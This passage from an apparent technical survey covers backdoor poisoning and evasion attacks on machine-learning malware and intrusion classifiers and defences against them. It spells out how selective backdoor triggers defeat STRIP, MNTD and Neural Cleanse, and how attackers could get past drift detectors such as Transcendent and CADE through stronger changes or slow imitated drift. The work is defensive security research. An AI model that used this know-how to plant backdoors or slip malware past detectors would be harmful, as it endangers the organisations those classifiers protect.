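The Jigsaw Puzzle attack breaks the assumption by protecting only the attacker's own malware family, since criminals have little reason to protect anyone else's. The attacker looks for a small set of added features that makes the classifier label this family as benign but doesn't change how it labels other malware or benign apps. The algorithm alternates between improving this trigger and retraining a local model poisoned with it. The attacker then adds the trigger to benign apps, which keep their correct labels.

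Yang and colleagues tested the attack on about 150,000 Android apps and ten malware families, poisoning just 0.1% of the training set. The success rate on the chosen family ranged from 74% to 98%. The trigger's effect on other malware varied much more. The trigger for the Leadbolt family hid 93% of Leadbolt but only 9% of other malware, while the Cussul trigger hid 92% of Cussul and 66% of other malware. Cussul shares many features with other malware, which makes it hard to target alone.

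The attack also worked with code that could go into real apps. The researchers collected pieces of code from benign apps and could use them to add 2,171 of the 10,000 features. Triggers built from these pieces, including their side effects, had success rates of 79%, 92% and 93% on three families.

They then tested four defences against the feature-space attack on three malware families. For comparison, they tested two of these defences against an ordinary backdoor that hides any malware.

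| Defence | What it examines | Ordinary backdoor | Jigsaw Puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Incoming files | AUC 0.801 | AUC 0.396–0.486 |
| MNTD, fixed queries | The model | AUC 0.836 | AUC 0.508–0.557 |
| MNTD, tuned queries | The model | AUC 0.960 | AUC 0.518–0.545 |
| Activation Clustering | Training data | Not reported | No useful separation |
| Neural Cleanse | The model | Not reported | Triggers of 20–28 features, against 21 in clean models |

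STRIP mixes an incoming file's features with those of many clean files and checks whether the classifier's verdict stays the same. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 15% of clean inputs, it missed about a third of inputs with the ordinary trigger and almost 90% of those with a Jigsaw Puzzle trigger.

Activation Clustering divides each class into two groups by the network's internal activations and treats a small group as a sign of poisoning. It flagged the malware class in every model, although the attack poisons no malware. It also flagged the benign class in two of the three clean models and two of the three poisoned ones.

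The MNTD comparison is a little unfair. For the ordinary backdoor, the defender drew random triggers from the top benign features, where the attacker's trigger also came from. For Jigsaw Puzzle, the defender had to draw from all 10,000 features. But MNTD also failed against the version built from real code, even when the defender knew which 2,171 features the attacker could add. Yang and colleagues didn't train MNTD on shadow models with selective backdoors, which might have helped.

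The Neural Cleanse result is harder to interpret because the method was not tested on the ordinary backdoor. It may have failed because the trigger was selective, or because the two-class adaptation would have missed any trigger.

A defender could run the greedy search separately on each malware family, but the dataset has 400 families. If each search has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm, a clean model would produce about 20 false alarms. Small families are especially difficult because, even in a clean model, changing a few values may be enough to change the verdict on every sample. Yang and colleagues note that the attacker can also divide a family into smaller groups and use a different trigger for each.

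### Checking the weights or repairing the model

A defender may be able to detect a backdoor without finding its trigger. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) inspect only the weights and biases in the final layer of an image network. A backdoor has to raise the target class's score whenever the trigger appears, and training often does this by changing that class's final weights in unusual ways. Their method detected 97.17% of the backdoored models in a collection of more than 5,000, with a false-positive rate of 0.95%. It took about a millisecond per model and used no data. They report that Neural Cleanse takes over eight days for a network with 250 classes.

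The speed is attractive to a company that checks many models, but boosted trees have no final layer. A two-class neural network often has a single output, so there are no other classes to compare with.

The other option is to repair the model whether or not it has a backdoor. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) do this in *PBP* by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small amount of data. They first compared the neurons most important to the backdoor in a clean and a backdoored neural network trained on EMBER. Adding the trigger to malware hardly changed those neurons' activations in the clean network but shifted them substantially in the backdoored one, where the shift grew from layer to layer.

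PBP trains a separate noise model on clean data to help identify neurons that are likely to behave this way. It then fine-tunes the suspect network on clean data but reverses the direction of the updates for those neurons, which weakens their influence. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or how the attacker planted it.

Nguyen and colleagues tested PBP on Windows and Android malware, against Severi and colleagues' SHAP-guided attack and Jigsaw Puzzle. They report that it reduced attack success from 100% to almost 0% using clean data equal to 1% of the training set. For EMBER, 1% of the labelled files would be 6,000. Selective Amnesia failed on botnet traffic with the same percentage of clean data, but the two results are hard to compare because the data and attacks differ.

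PBP looks like the best available option for a neural network that may contain a selective backdoor, because the defender doesn't have to guess which family the attacker wants to protect. It relies on neuron activations, so it can't repair boosted trees.

Confirming that a repair worked is also difficult. The researchers could measure attack success because they planted the triggers themselves, but a buyer doesn't have the attacker's trigger. The buyer could plant a known backdoor in a copy of the model, run PBP on the copy, and check that the known trigger stops working and that accuracy on clean files doesn't drop much. The buyer shouldn't trust the repair if the planted backdoor survives, but even if it disappears, the attacker's backdoor might remain, particularly if it uses a very different kind of trigger.

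## Flagging evasive malware and traffic by their attribution patterns

Screening the training data and repairing the model don't stop evasion, so the defender also has to check inputs as they arrive. A run-time detector does this by examining the attribution pattern behind each verdict and flagging inputs whose pattern is unusual for the assigned label.

### How a run-time detector works

Before deployment, the defender computes attributions for a collection of trusted inputs and groups the patterns by the class the classifier predicted. The defender fits a model of the ordinary patterns in each group, then sets an alarm threshold using trusted inputs kept out of the fitting. Each new input goes through four steps:

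1. Classify the input.
2. Compute its attributions, with the same method and reference data as before.
3. Measure how far the pattern departs from ordinary patterns in the predicted class.
4. If the departure exceeds the threshold, reject the input or escalate it, for example to a sandbox or an analyst.

A sample's attribution pattern must be compared with those of other samples that received the same predicted label. Evasive ransomware is labelled benign, so it should be compared with harmless programs that were also labelled benign. Harmless programs would look as anomalous as evasive ones to a detector fitted only to the attribution patterns of ordinary malware.

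If the defender sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of clean inputs, the detector will flag about 10,000 of every million clean inputs. Evasive inputs may be much rarer than that, in which case most flagged inputs are clean, so escalating them is usually safer than rejecting them.

### Training on known attacks or on clean inputs only

A defender can generate evasive inputs with published attack algorithms and train a two-class model to distinguish their attribution patterns from those of clean inputs. The model learns which deviations matter and can ignore harmless ones. This only helps against future attacks whose patterns resemble those of the attacks in the training set.

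A one-class detector trains only on clean inputs and flags anything that doesn't resemble them. It requires no assumptions about the attacker's algorithm, but it does depend on evasive patterns falling outside the normal range and on clean inputs continuing to resemble the training data. A new compiler or type of device could therefore cause false alarms.

### The first detectors, on images

Fidel and colleagues trained a detector on the SHAP patterns of normal images and adversarial images from known attacks. For CIFAR-10, each pattern had 640 SHAP values, one for each combination of 64 neurons and ten classes, and the training set had 10,134 adversarial and 19,463 normal images. To simulate an unknown attack, they left one attack out of training at a time and tested the detector on it. Leaving the attack out changed the AUC from 0.966 to 0.965 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.967 to 0.973 on MNIST,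 a set of handwritten digits.

This test is easier than it sounds because each left-out attack was one algorithm paired with one way of measuring the size of the change. The detector could still train on the same algorithm with a different measure. Fidel and colleagues also didn't test a detector based on the classifier's confidence on the same attacks.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, use a much simpler summary of the pattern. Their leave-one-out attribution sets one feature to zero and records how much the probability of the predicted class c falls:

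$$\phi_i(x) = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{(i)})$$

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the image with feature i set to zero. They found that these attributions vary more within an adversarial image than within a natural one, and measured this variation with the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. A defender can set a threshold on this range without any examples of attacks.

The threshold works poorly if the attacker pushes the image well past the decision boundary, so that the network is confident in the wrong class. ML-LOO therefore also measures the spread of attributions for neurons in the hidden layers, and combines the measurements with a logistic regression. The regression has to be trained on known attacks, and for each attack Yang and colleagues used 1,000 adversarial images and their originals.

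The ML-LOO paper compared its method with three detectors that use hidden-layer activations instead of attributions. One test used a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that alters the label. At a 1% false-positive rate, ML-LOO caught 86% of the adversarial images and the best of the other detectors caught 57%. This is good evidence that attributions can add something to activations, at least for images, but the result varies a lot between settings. With a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, ML-LOO caught only 7% of the Carlini–Wagner images, although its AUC was 0.958.

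Yang and colleagues also trained ML-LOO on images from the Carlini–Wagner attack alone and tested it on other attacks. The figures below are for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Attack | Caught after training on that attack | Caught after training on Carlini–Wagner only |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack (uses only the predicted labels) | 92% | 82% |
| DeepFool (smallest change that crosses the boundary) | 89% | 72% |
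| JSMA (changes few pixels) | 46% | 45% |
| FGSM (one fixed-size step along the gradient) | 82% | 4% |

They conclude that detectors trained on Carlini–Wagner images can detect unknown attacks. That seems fair for the first two rows, where the attacks also look for small changes, but 4% is close to useless.

### How much confidence already reveals

An attack that makes the smallest possible change, such as DeepFool, tends to leave the input just past the decision boundary. A defender could catch many such inputs by escalating every verdict with a borderline score, without computing any attributions. A high detection rate against DeepFool therefore doesn't show that attributions are needed.

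One of the ML-LOO experiments largely removes this shortcut. Yang and colleagues varied the strength of the Carlini–Wagner attack so that the network was about as confident on the adversarial images as on the originals. At a 1% false-positive rate, ML-LOO caught only 25% of the adversarial images, but no activation-based detector caught more than 4%, so attributions still helped.

The detector's performance also depended on the attack strengths it had trained on. After training on this mixture, it caught 87% of high-confidence images but only 12% of low-confidence ones. When trained specifically on low-confidence images, it caught 86% of them. An attacker who wants to avoid detection can easily adjust the confidence of an attack.

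### What changes for malware

The spread measure needs to be adapted for malware. Nearly all the features in a Drebin vector are already zero, and setting those to zero changes nothing, so more than three quarters of the attributions are exactly zero in any normal app. The 25th and 75th percentiles are then both zero, which makes the interquartile range zero for clean and evasive apps alike. A defender would have to measure spread only over the features an app has.

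Leave-one-out attributions also take one extra run of the classifier per feature. For an EMBER vector, that would be 2,351 runs for every file.

### Moving the idea to network traffic

*Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI Based Intrusion Detection* (2021) describes a framework that trains a support vector machine on traffic records and uses LIME to explain the records labelled normal. It then uses those explanations to analyse the classifier's predictions and detect adversarial inputs. LIME is a risky choice for this because its explanations vary so much between runs. A detector would have to average over many runs to avoid mistaking this variation for an attack.

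*Robust Intrusion Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies explanation-based detection to Radio Resource Control, which manages connections between phones and base stations in a mobile network. It evaluates the detector in real time and adds an automatic response.

Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed experiment on traffic in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*. They trained a neural network on part of CIC-IoT2023, a dataset of traffic from 105 smart devices that includes 33 kinds of attack. The network uses 39 features to label flows benign or malicious.

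They then built a one-class detector:

1. Compute SHAP vectors for clean malicious flows with DeepExplainer, a fast approximation based on DeepLIFT.
2. Train an autoencoder on these vectors. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input to a shorter vector and then tries to rebuild the original.
3. Measure the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between a SHAP vector z and the rebuilt version ẑ, written ‖z − ẑ‖².
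4. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the error on clean validation data, which came to 0.02.
5. Flag any flow with a larger error.

The idea is that an autoencoder rebuilds familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. ("Clean" here means that nobody has altered the flow to fool the classifier. A clean malicious flow is still part of a real attack, such as a denial-of-service attack.)

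Sharma and colleagues tested the detector on 10,000 clean flows and 10,000 altered flows for each of three algorithms: FGSM, DeepFool and PGD, which takes many small gradient steps where FGSM takes one. All three were new to the autoencoder, which had trained only on clean data. The comparison model had trained on FGSM examples, so only DeepFool and PGD were new to it.

| Test inputs | Errors by the SHAP detector | Errors by the comparison model |
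|---|---|---|
| 10,000 clean flows | 45 wrongly flagged | 265 wrongly flagged |
| 10,000 FGSM flows | 52 missed | 1,023 missed |
| 10,000 PGD flows | 0 missed | 790 missed |
| 10,000 DeepFool flows | 96 missed | 3,351 missed |

A detector that catches at least 99% of each kind of attack without training on any would be remarkable. The false-positive rate of 0.45% is also low.

### A simpler explanation for the 99%

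SHAP values add up to the difference between the classifier's score for an input and its average score, so a SHAP vector also reveals the verdict. Suppose the average score is 0.5, and consider three flows with invented scores:

| Flow | Malware score | Sum of SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary malicious flow | 0.98 | +0.48 |
| Evasive malicious flow | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| Ordinary benign flow | 0.03 | −0.47 |

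An autoencoder trained on the first kind of flow would probably reconstruct the second badly just because the sum has the wrong sign, and the same could happen with the third.

Sharma and colleagues say that the detector takes the SHAP vectors of malicious samples as input. If their 10,000 clean test flows were also malicious, the test mostly measured whether the classifier's verdict had changed, and the classifier's own score would show that about as well. In deployment, the defender needs to separate evasive flows from ordinary benign ones, and the published results don't show that the detector can do this.

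The comparison model doesn't settle the matter because it is hard to tell what it was. Sharma and colleagues describe it as trained on adversarial examples, but also describe both models as autoencoders trained only on clean data. They don't report a detector that uses raw features or the classifier's confidence.

They also altered only feature vectors, and their attacks limited the total size of the change but didn't keep related features consistent. Some altered vectors may therefore have described impossible traffic, and a few simple rules might catch many of those without attributions. The paper doesn't give the size limit, so it is hard to judge how conspicuous the changes were.

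The analysis of individual attacks has a smaller problem. The average attributions under FGSM and DeepFool are identical for all 39 features, although the detector missed 52 flows from one attack and 96 from the other. The two algorithms work quite differently, so the match is probably a copying error.

### Comparing an altered flow with its original

Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, measured how much an attack changes an explanation. They trained two recurrent neural networks, an LSTM and a GRU, to sort traffic from the TON_IoT dataset into normal traffic and nine kinds of attack. Each input was a sequence of five consecutive flows. Both networks were about 96% accurate on clean data. The FGSM attack reduced accuracy to 61% for the LSTM and 51% for the GRU, and the strongest PGD setting reduced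 it to 33% and 35%, respectively.

Maseno and colleagues define drift as the average absolute difference between the SHAP values of the original input and those of the altered one. A second score, overlap, counts how many of the most influential features the two explanations share. A simple rule flags an input if its drift is high or its overlap is low, but a logistic regression on six such measurements did better. They describe drift as informative but not perfectly separable.

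A real defender never sees the original, because the attacker sends only the altered version. In part of the evaluation, the correct answer was also defined by whether the classifier's label had changed between the two versions, so anyone with both versions could get a perfect score by comparing the labels. To use drift in practice, the defender would need a substitute for the original, such as the average pattern of the predicted class or earlier traffic from the same device. Drift would then also include the ordinary differences between real flows, so it would almost certainly be a weaker signal.

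These were altered vectors too, and many could not have come from real traffic. The preprocessing turned categories into whole-number codes, and FGSM shifts nearly every feature up or down by a small amount. A category with code 1 might become 1.1, which matches no category. Any change of label also counted as a successful attack. If a network labels a password attack as a scanning attack, the operator still gets an alarm, so the reported evasion rates of 37% and 47% overstate how much malicious traffic would pass as normal.

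### Do evasive inputs lean on many weak features?

Fidel and colleagues suggest why attribution patterns might reveal evasion. They borrow a distinction between robust features, such as the wheels in an image of a car, which small changes to the input can't alter much, and non-robust features, which help prediction but are fragile. An attack limited to small pixel changes has to leave the robust features alone and work through many fragile ones, so the classifier's decision should depend on the fragile features more than usual. In one example, an image of a car altered to be classified as a cat had an attribution pattern that mixed parts of both classes, though they call their reading of this pattern speculation.

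The figures from Sharma and colleagues fit this account. On clean flows, the top five features made up about 63% of total attribution. Under PGD, the top five made up about 44%. (Both percentages are approximate because they are calculated from average attributions that the paper rescales to a maximum of 1.) The time between packets rose from 33rd place to 4th, and a feature for Telnet, an old remote-login protocol, rose from 37th to 10th. However, the average would also look evenly spread if each altered flow relied on a few features but different flows relied on different ones.

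Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, provide a partial test. They asked whether a classifier that spreads its verdict over many features is harder to evade. One of their measures of evenness divides the average size of the attributions by the largest:

$$\mathcal{E}_2(r) = \frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{\sum_i |r_i|}{\max_i |r_i|}$$

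Here r is the attribution pattern and m is the number of attributions counted. Ten attributions of 0.1 each give an evenness of 1. One attribution of 0.91 and nine of 0.01 give about 0.11, although both sets sum to 1.

Melis and colleagues tested five classifiers on Android apps from the Drebin collection and the newer Tesseract collection. The attacker knew the classifier and could only add features to an app's vector. Additions are the most realistic kind of change, but the researchers didn't build the altered apps. They point out that a defender could undo some additions by ignoring code that never runs.

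With Integrated Gradients, evenness and robustness were positively correlated for every classifier. The correlations for a closely related measure of evenness ranged from 0.47 to 0.89 on Drebin and from 0.18 to 0.88 on Tesseract. Raw gradients were unreliable, with a correlation of −0.78 for one classifier. Attackers had to add more than 20 features on average to fool Sec-SVM, a linear classifier that caps the weight of each feature, but Sec-SVM caught slightly less malware under normal conditions.

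Evenness is a weaker guide to individual files. For one malware sample, Sec-SVM had an evenness of 66% and the attacker needed 31 additions to evade detection. For another, its evenness was only 53%, but the attacker needed 39.

The Android results suggest that the verdict on an evasive app often depends on a few strong features rather than many weak ones. For example, an app might have a malware score of 3.1, where any score below zero counts as benign. If the attacker can find benign features with a weight of −1, adding four is enough, and the verdict then depends heavily on those four. If the classifier caps weights at 0.25, as Sec-SVM typically did in this study, the attacker needs 13. The reliance on many weak features comes from the cap or, in the image and traffic experiments, from attacks that may change every feature, but each one only slightly.

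A detector that looks only for unusually even attributions would therefore catch some attacks and miss others. An autoencoder can flag both unusually even and unusually uneven attributions, since it flags any pattern it can't rebuild. For apps, it might be better to look for strong malicious contributions that are outweighed by benign ones. A defender could add up the malicious contributions in every app the classifier labels benign and escalate the apps with the largest totals. Melis and colleagues studied how robust classifiers are and didn't try to detect evasive apps, so their results don't show whether this would work.

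### A fair test on working malware

The traffic experiments leave open whether attribution patterns reveal anything that less compute-intensive signals don't. The test proposed below could answer that for malware, but it has no published results.

1. Create evasive files that still run and still behave maliciously, for example by transplanting code from benign apps as Pierazzi and colleagues did. Keep only those the classifier labels benign.
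2. Pair each one with an ordinary benign file that has nearly the same malware score, so that confidence can't separate them.
3. Train three one-class detectors of the same design on ordinary files labelled benign. Give the first attribution patterns, the second raw features, and the third both.
4. Set each threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of clean benign files, and compare how many evasive files each detector catches.
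5. Repeat with evasive files from a different kind of attack, without retraining.

If a detector that uses both raw features and attributions does no better than one that uses only raw features, the defender can skip computing attributions for each file.

The amount of computation an explanation needs depends mostly on the classifier. Sharma and colleagues call their method fast and suitable for devices with limited resources, but they ran it on a data-centre graphics card and don't report the time per flow. Maseno and colleagues found that KernelSHAP needed so much computation that they used it on only 100 pairs of inputs and switched to a gradient-based method for the larger evaluation. Boosted trees are much faster to explain. El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured 0.1 milliseconds per explanation for XGBoost, so one machine could explain about 10,000 flows a second, not counting the time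 the second detector needs.

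## Telling concept drift from deliberate manipulation

When a run-time detector flags an unusual attribution pattern, an analyst has to find out what caused it. Someone may have altered the file to fool the classifier, but a new malware family, a compiler update or a change to the company's network can produce an equally unusual pattern, because the training data contained nothing like it. The cause matters because the classifier should learn from ordinary change, but learning from manipulated files may be what the attacker wants.

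### Why a higher score doesn't settle it

An anomaly score measures how far an input lies from the reference data, regardless of the cause. Harmless changes can be very large. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a legitimate user in a corporate login dataset who logged in to 45 destinations in the first week, 362 in the third and 42 in the fifth. An intruder moving through the network might look much the same. Deliberate changes can be small, since an attacker may need to add only a few features to an app. Raising the alarm threshold could therefore miss attacks while still flagging harmless changes.

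Drift and attacks also overlap. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, point out that malware authors keep changing their code to avoid detection because they profit from doing so. Much ordinary malware drift is therefore deliberate, though it may be aimed at antivirus products in general. The analyst has the narrower task of determining whether someone chose a sample's feature values for their effect on this kind of classifier.

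### CADE: which features make a sample unfamiliar

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, look for samples that fit none of the classes in the training data, such as malware from a new family. CADE works as follows:

1. Train an autoencoder on the labelled training data, with an extra penalty that groups each class tightly in the compressed representation.
2. Find the centre of each class and the median distance of its samples from that centre.
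3. Measure a new sample's distance from each centre. Take the difference from the class's median distance and divide it by the class's median absolute deviation.
4. Flag the sample if the result exceeds 3.5 for every class.
5. Rank the flagged samples by their distance from the nearest centre, so that analysts see the most unfamiliar ones first.

For two training samples i and j at distance d in the compressed representation, the extra penalty is

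$$(1-y_{ij})\,d_{ij}^2+y_{ij}\,\max(0,\;m-d_{ij})^2$$

Here y is 0 if the two samples belong to the same class and 1 if they don't. The loss penalizes samples of the same class more the further apart they are, and penalizes samples of different classes only if they are closer together than m.

CADE explains why a new sample is far from the centre of its closest class, rather than explaining the classifier's verdict. It takes the training sample nearest that centre and searches for a small set of feature values that would bring the new sample close to the centre if copied into it. For FakeDoc, an Android malware family left out of training, CADE selected about 45 of 1,340 features on average. Copying those values cut the distance by 98.8%, and 97.64% of the samples no longer counted as drifting. For a network attack, copying about 16 of 83 values cut the distance by 79.9%, but only 1.41% of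 the flows no longer counted as drifting.

CADE's average F1 score for finding unseen classes was 0.96 on both Android malware and network traffic. An earlier system, Transcend, scored 0.80 on the malware and 0.65 on the traffic. These are the highest scores reached anywhere in each ranked list, so they assume the analyst knows where to stop. On Windows malware from a security company, CADE scored 0.95 with ten known families and 0.87 with fifteen. Many of the false alarms were new variants of known families, which an analyst might still want to see.

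One of the Windows families shows why CADE can't identify manipulation. The company had noticed that Tinba, a banking trojan, was unusually good at evading machine-learning detectors. CADE picked out 45 features, including a linker option for large memory addresses, the common packer UPX and an imported encryption library. Yang and colleagues note that 64-bit compilers turn the linker option on by default. The option could be a side effect of a new compiler, or someone could have kept it because it helped with evasion. CADE's explanation would be the same in both cases. Yang and colleagues leave attacks on CADE itself to future work.

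CADE's autoencoder is also separate from the deployed classifier. *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) criticises it for neglecting patterns the classifier relies on. A later version of that paper, *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024), adds behaviour concepts to the drift detector's training. Behavioural explanations would be easier to check in a sandbox than a list of linker options.

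### Transcendent: which verdicts to reject

Transcendent, the system that Barbero and colleagues built to improve on Transcend, decides whether to accept each verdict of an existing classifier. It first gives the new sample a nonconformity score α*, which says how poorly the sample fits its predicted class. It then compares this score with the scores of calibration samples, which are past examples of that class:

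$$p=\frac{\text{number of calibration samples with }\alpha\ge\alpha^*}{\text{number of calibration samples}}$$

A low p-value means few past examples of the class fit it as badly as the new sample does. Transcendent rejects the classifier's verdict if the p-value falls below a threshold for that class, and the sample goes to an analyst or another tool.

Barbero and colleagues trained on Android apps from 2014, tested on apps from the next four years, and chose thresholds that rejected less than 15% of samples during calibration. The original Transcend retrained the classifier once for every training sample, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time here. A version of Transcendent that sets aside one calibration set took 11.5 hours. Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. At a 15% rejection rate, about 530 apps a day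 would produce that many rejections, so a larger company would need to automate most of the follow-up.

An attacker may be able to get past Transcendent's rejection test by making a stronger change to the app. For a linear classifier like Drebin's, the Transcendent paper illustrates a nonconformity score based on distance from the decision boundary, where samples near the boundary fit worst. Suppose an evasive app lands just on the benign side, and only 30 of 1,000 benign calibration apps are at least as close to the boundary. Its p-value is 0.03, so Transcendent rejects the benign verdict at a threshold of 0.10. If the attacker adds more benign features until 400 calibration apps are at least as close, the p-value rises to 0.40 and Transcendent accepts the verdict.

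### OWAD: when normal behaviour changes

Han and colleagues designed OWAD for one-class intrusion detectors, which train only on normal activity. OWAD has four steps:

1. Rescale the detector's outputs so that each one shows where a sample ranks among normal samples.
2. Compare the distribution of old and new outputs with a permutation test, which shuffles the samples between the two groups to see how large a difference chance would produce.
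3. If the distributions differ, select a small set of new samples that accounts for most of the change, and ask an analyst to remove any real anomalies.
4. Update the detector on the remaining samples, while limiting changes to parameters that still matter for the old data.

Han and colleagues tried OWAD on logs from a Chinese power-grid company. The table gives the number of false alarms on three devices. The last column is for week 18, after an update in week 9.

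| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No shift detected |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

The selected logs also helped analysts find the causes. On device B, the number of users and the use of a file-transfer service had changed dramatically, while device C ran its services in a different order after a system update. Labelling about 200 logs on one device took about half an hour.

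The company had no record of real attacks in these logs, so the test doesn't show whether the updated detectors would still catch one. Han and colleagues say that their kind of detector can't distinguish normal drift from a real anomaly, which is why OWAD needs an analyst in step 3. They leave OWAD's robustness to attacks and wrong labels to future work.

### Drift and evasion put to the same detector

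*Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct comparison. The researchers asked whether an Android malware detector is less certain when its verdict is less reliable. They combined four neural-network detectors with six ways of estimating uncertainty, and tested the resulting 24 versions on apps from a different source, apps from a later period, and malware altered to evade detection.

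Uncertainty estimates helped with data from the different source and the later period, but they failed against evasion attacks, which could make them useless. Li and colleagues call uncertainty for adversarial examples an open problem. A confident benign verdict is therefore not evidence that nobody tampered with the file. High confidence doesn't clearly indicate an attack either, since a classifier may also assign a new family to the wrong class with high confidence, as Yang and colleagues note.

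KIT's *Detecting Adversarial Malware Examples as Concept Drift* (2021) describes a thesis that tests CADE on adversarial Android malware, including attacks on real apps as well as feature vectors. The better CADE detects these samples, the more useful its alarms are, but the harder it is to tell from an alarm whether the cause is drift or manipulation. *Learn to Adapt* (2022) injects poisoned samples into a drift detector's data and measures how much accuracy the detector loses, a test that CADE and OWAD also need.

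Newer work tries to reduce the labelling. *SEED* (2026) updates malware detectors with partly labelled data, and *Correcting False Alarms from Unseen* (2025) adapts anomaly detectors for graphs, such as networks of linked accounts, without any new labels. This makes sense when analysts can label only a few dozen samples a day, but it means fewer people look at the data before the model learns from it.

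### Five checks for a suspicious group

The checks below are for files that the classifier labels benign but whose attribution patterns look unusual. An analyst should first group files with similar patterns, because several checks need more than one file. The suggested order puts the quickest checks first, and its error rate is unknown.

1. **Are the unusual features easy to edit?** If the anomaly involves a timestamp, file size or version number, an attacker could have caused it, but so could a compiler. If it involves features that are hard to change in a working file, manipulation is less likely.
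2. **Do unrelated files share an exact combination of values?** Programs by different publishers, with different purposes, have little reason to match on several unusual values unless they share a build tool. The analyst can test the innocent explanation by compiling a small program with the suspected tool and extracting its features.
3. **Does removing the combination restore a malicious verdict?** Replace the shared values with values from several ordinary files and run the classifier again. Do the same to a control group of ordinary benign files. If far more of the suspicious files become malicious, the combination was outweighing evidence of malware.
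4. **Does the program's behaviour match its features?** Run the files in a sandbox. Harmful behaviour shows that the benign verdict is wrong. If the features behind that verdict also correspond to code that never runs, someone may have added them as a disguise. As Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks*, explain, static features can change while run-time behaviour stays the same.
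5. **Do submission dates and sources cluster?** A new compiler usually spreads through many publishers and stays in use. A burst from a few new accounts is more suspicious, especially just before a scheduled retraining.

The sandbox check has limits. Some malware stays inactive when it detects a sandbox, and ordinary programs contain plenty of unused library code. Features such as timestamps have no run-time behaviour to compare with.

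### One invented case, read two ways

Suppose a company flags 240 files in three weeks. The classifier labels all of them benign, and SHAP attributes those labels mostly to the same linker version, section count and fixed timestamp. The table shows what an analyst might find if a popular build tool had changed, and what they might find if someone had disguised malware.

| Check | Build tool changed | Disguised malware |
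|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-edit features | All three | All three |
| Files with the exact combination | 240 | 240 |
| Files labelled malicious after replacing the values | 6 | 190 |
| Files with harmful behaviour in the sandbox | 2 | 170 |
| Sources | 85 publishers, still arriving | 9 accounts, mostly within four days |

The first two checks give the same results in both cases. The third is much more informative, provided that few files in the control group change label. If replacing the values also makes the classifier label about 6 of 240 ordinary benign files malicious, then a count of 6 is unremarkable, while 190 is far above the control result.

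With a new malware family, by contrast, many files would behave harmfully in the sandbox. The classifier would relabel few of them as malicious after the replacement, because it never detected anything malicious in them.

Poisoned training files are the awkward case. Because they really are benign, their results for the third and fourth checks would mostly look like those in the build-tool column. The analyst then needs a test of what the files would teach the classifier:

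1. Train several copies of the classifier with the 240 files and several without them.
2. Write the shared values into malware that all the copies detect.
3. Count how many of the altered malware files each copy labels benign.

If the copies trained on the 240 files miss far more of the altered malware, those files create a shortcut that an attacker could use. The files could still have come from a legitimate build tool, because a classifier can learn the same shortcut from an accidental pattern. The company can therefore use the test to determine whether the files are safe to train on, but can infer little from it about intent.

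### Slow changes and copied trends

The main objection to this triage is that a patient attacker can imitate drift. The attacker could submit a few files a month through many accounts, vary the values slightly, or copy a combination from a compiler that is becoming popular.

Slow changes are especially dangerous if the company keeps updating its reference data. Suppose an attacker moves a group of files by one median absolute deviation a month. If the company refits CADE every month and accepts the previous files as normal, each new batch will score about 1, below the threshold of 3.5. The files would exceed the threshold in the fourth month if the company kept its original reference set. OWAD has a similar weakness, because the samples accepted in one round become part of the reference for the next. Keeping an old reference set will also flag a lot of harmless drift, but an analyst can at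 least see how far the data has moved.

Dates and sources are the easiest evidence to fake. The search for exact combinations fails if the attacker varies the values, and an attacker who copies an existing trend can make the combination look convincingly innocent. The replacement check still works if a small group of features disguises the malware, even when those features are common in legitimate software. It fails if the attacker spreads the change over many features or removes the evidence of malware instead of outweighing it.

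Evasive malware eventually has to do something harmful, so its sandbox behaviour is harder to fake. Sandbox behaviour doesn't help with poisoned benign files, so the best check for those is to compare retrained copies of the classifier. An attacker can't defeat this comparison by copying a trend, because it measures the files' effect on the classifier. But the analyst needs to know roughly which values to write into the malware, and a slowly changing trigger makes those values harder to identify.

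### What each verdict means for retraining

If the files are harmless and the change is ordinary, the company should add them to the training data as benign. It should also update the run-time detector's reference patterns and threshold, or the same software will keep causing alarms. The company should add files from a new malware family to the training data too, labeled as malicious.

Delaying these updates can leave a classifier less accurate. Yang and colleagues trained an Android classifier on one collection of apps and tested it on a somewhat newer one, where its F1 score was 0.70. Adding 150 labelled samples chosen by CADE to the training data raised the score to 0.92, compared with 0.74 for samples chosen by Transcend. The improvement may be smaller in practice. Barbero and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment for joining the same two collections, because the sudden difference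 between them makes drifting samples easier to find than they would be if the apps changed gradually.

*Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* recommends retraining only on drift samples and discarding adversarial ones. That is the right policy for suspected poison, because training on those files completes the attack even if their benign labels are correct. The policy seems too strict for evasive malware, because a file with a corrected label is a useful example of an attack the classifier missed. The company should also add benign files that contain the values the malware copied, so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat those values as malicious and block legitimate software.

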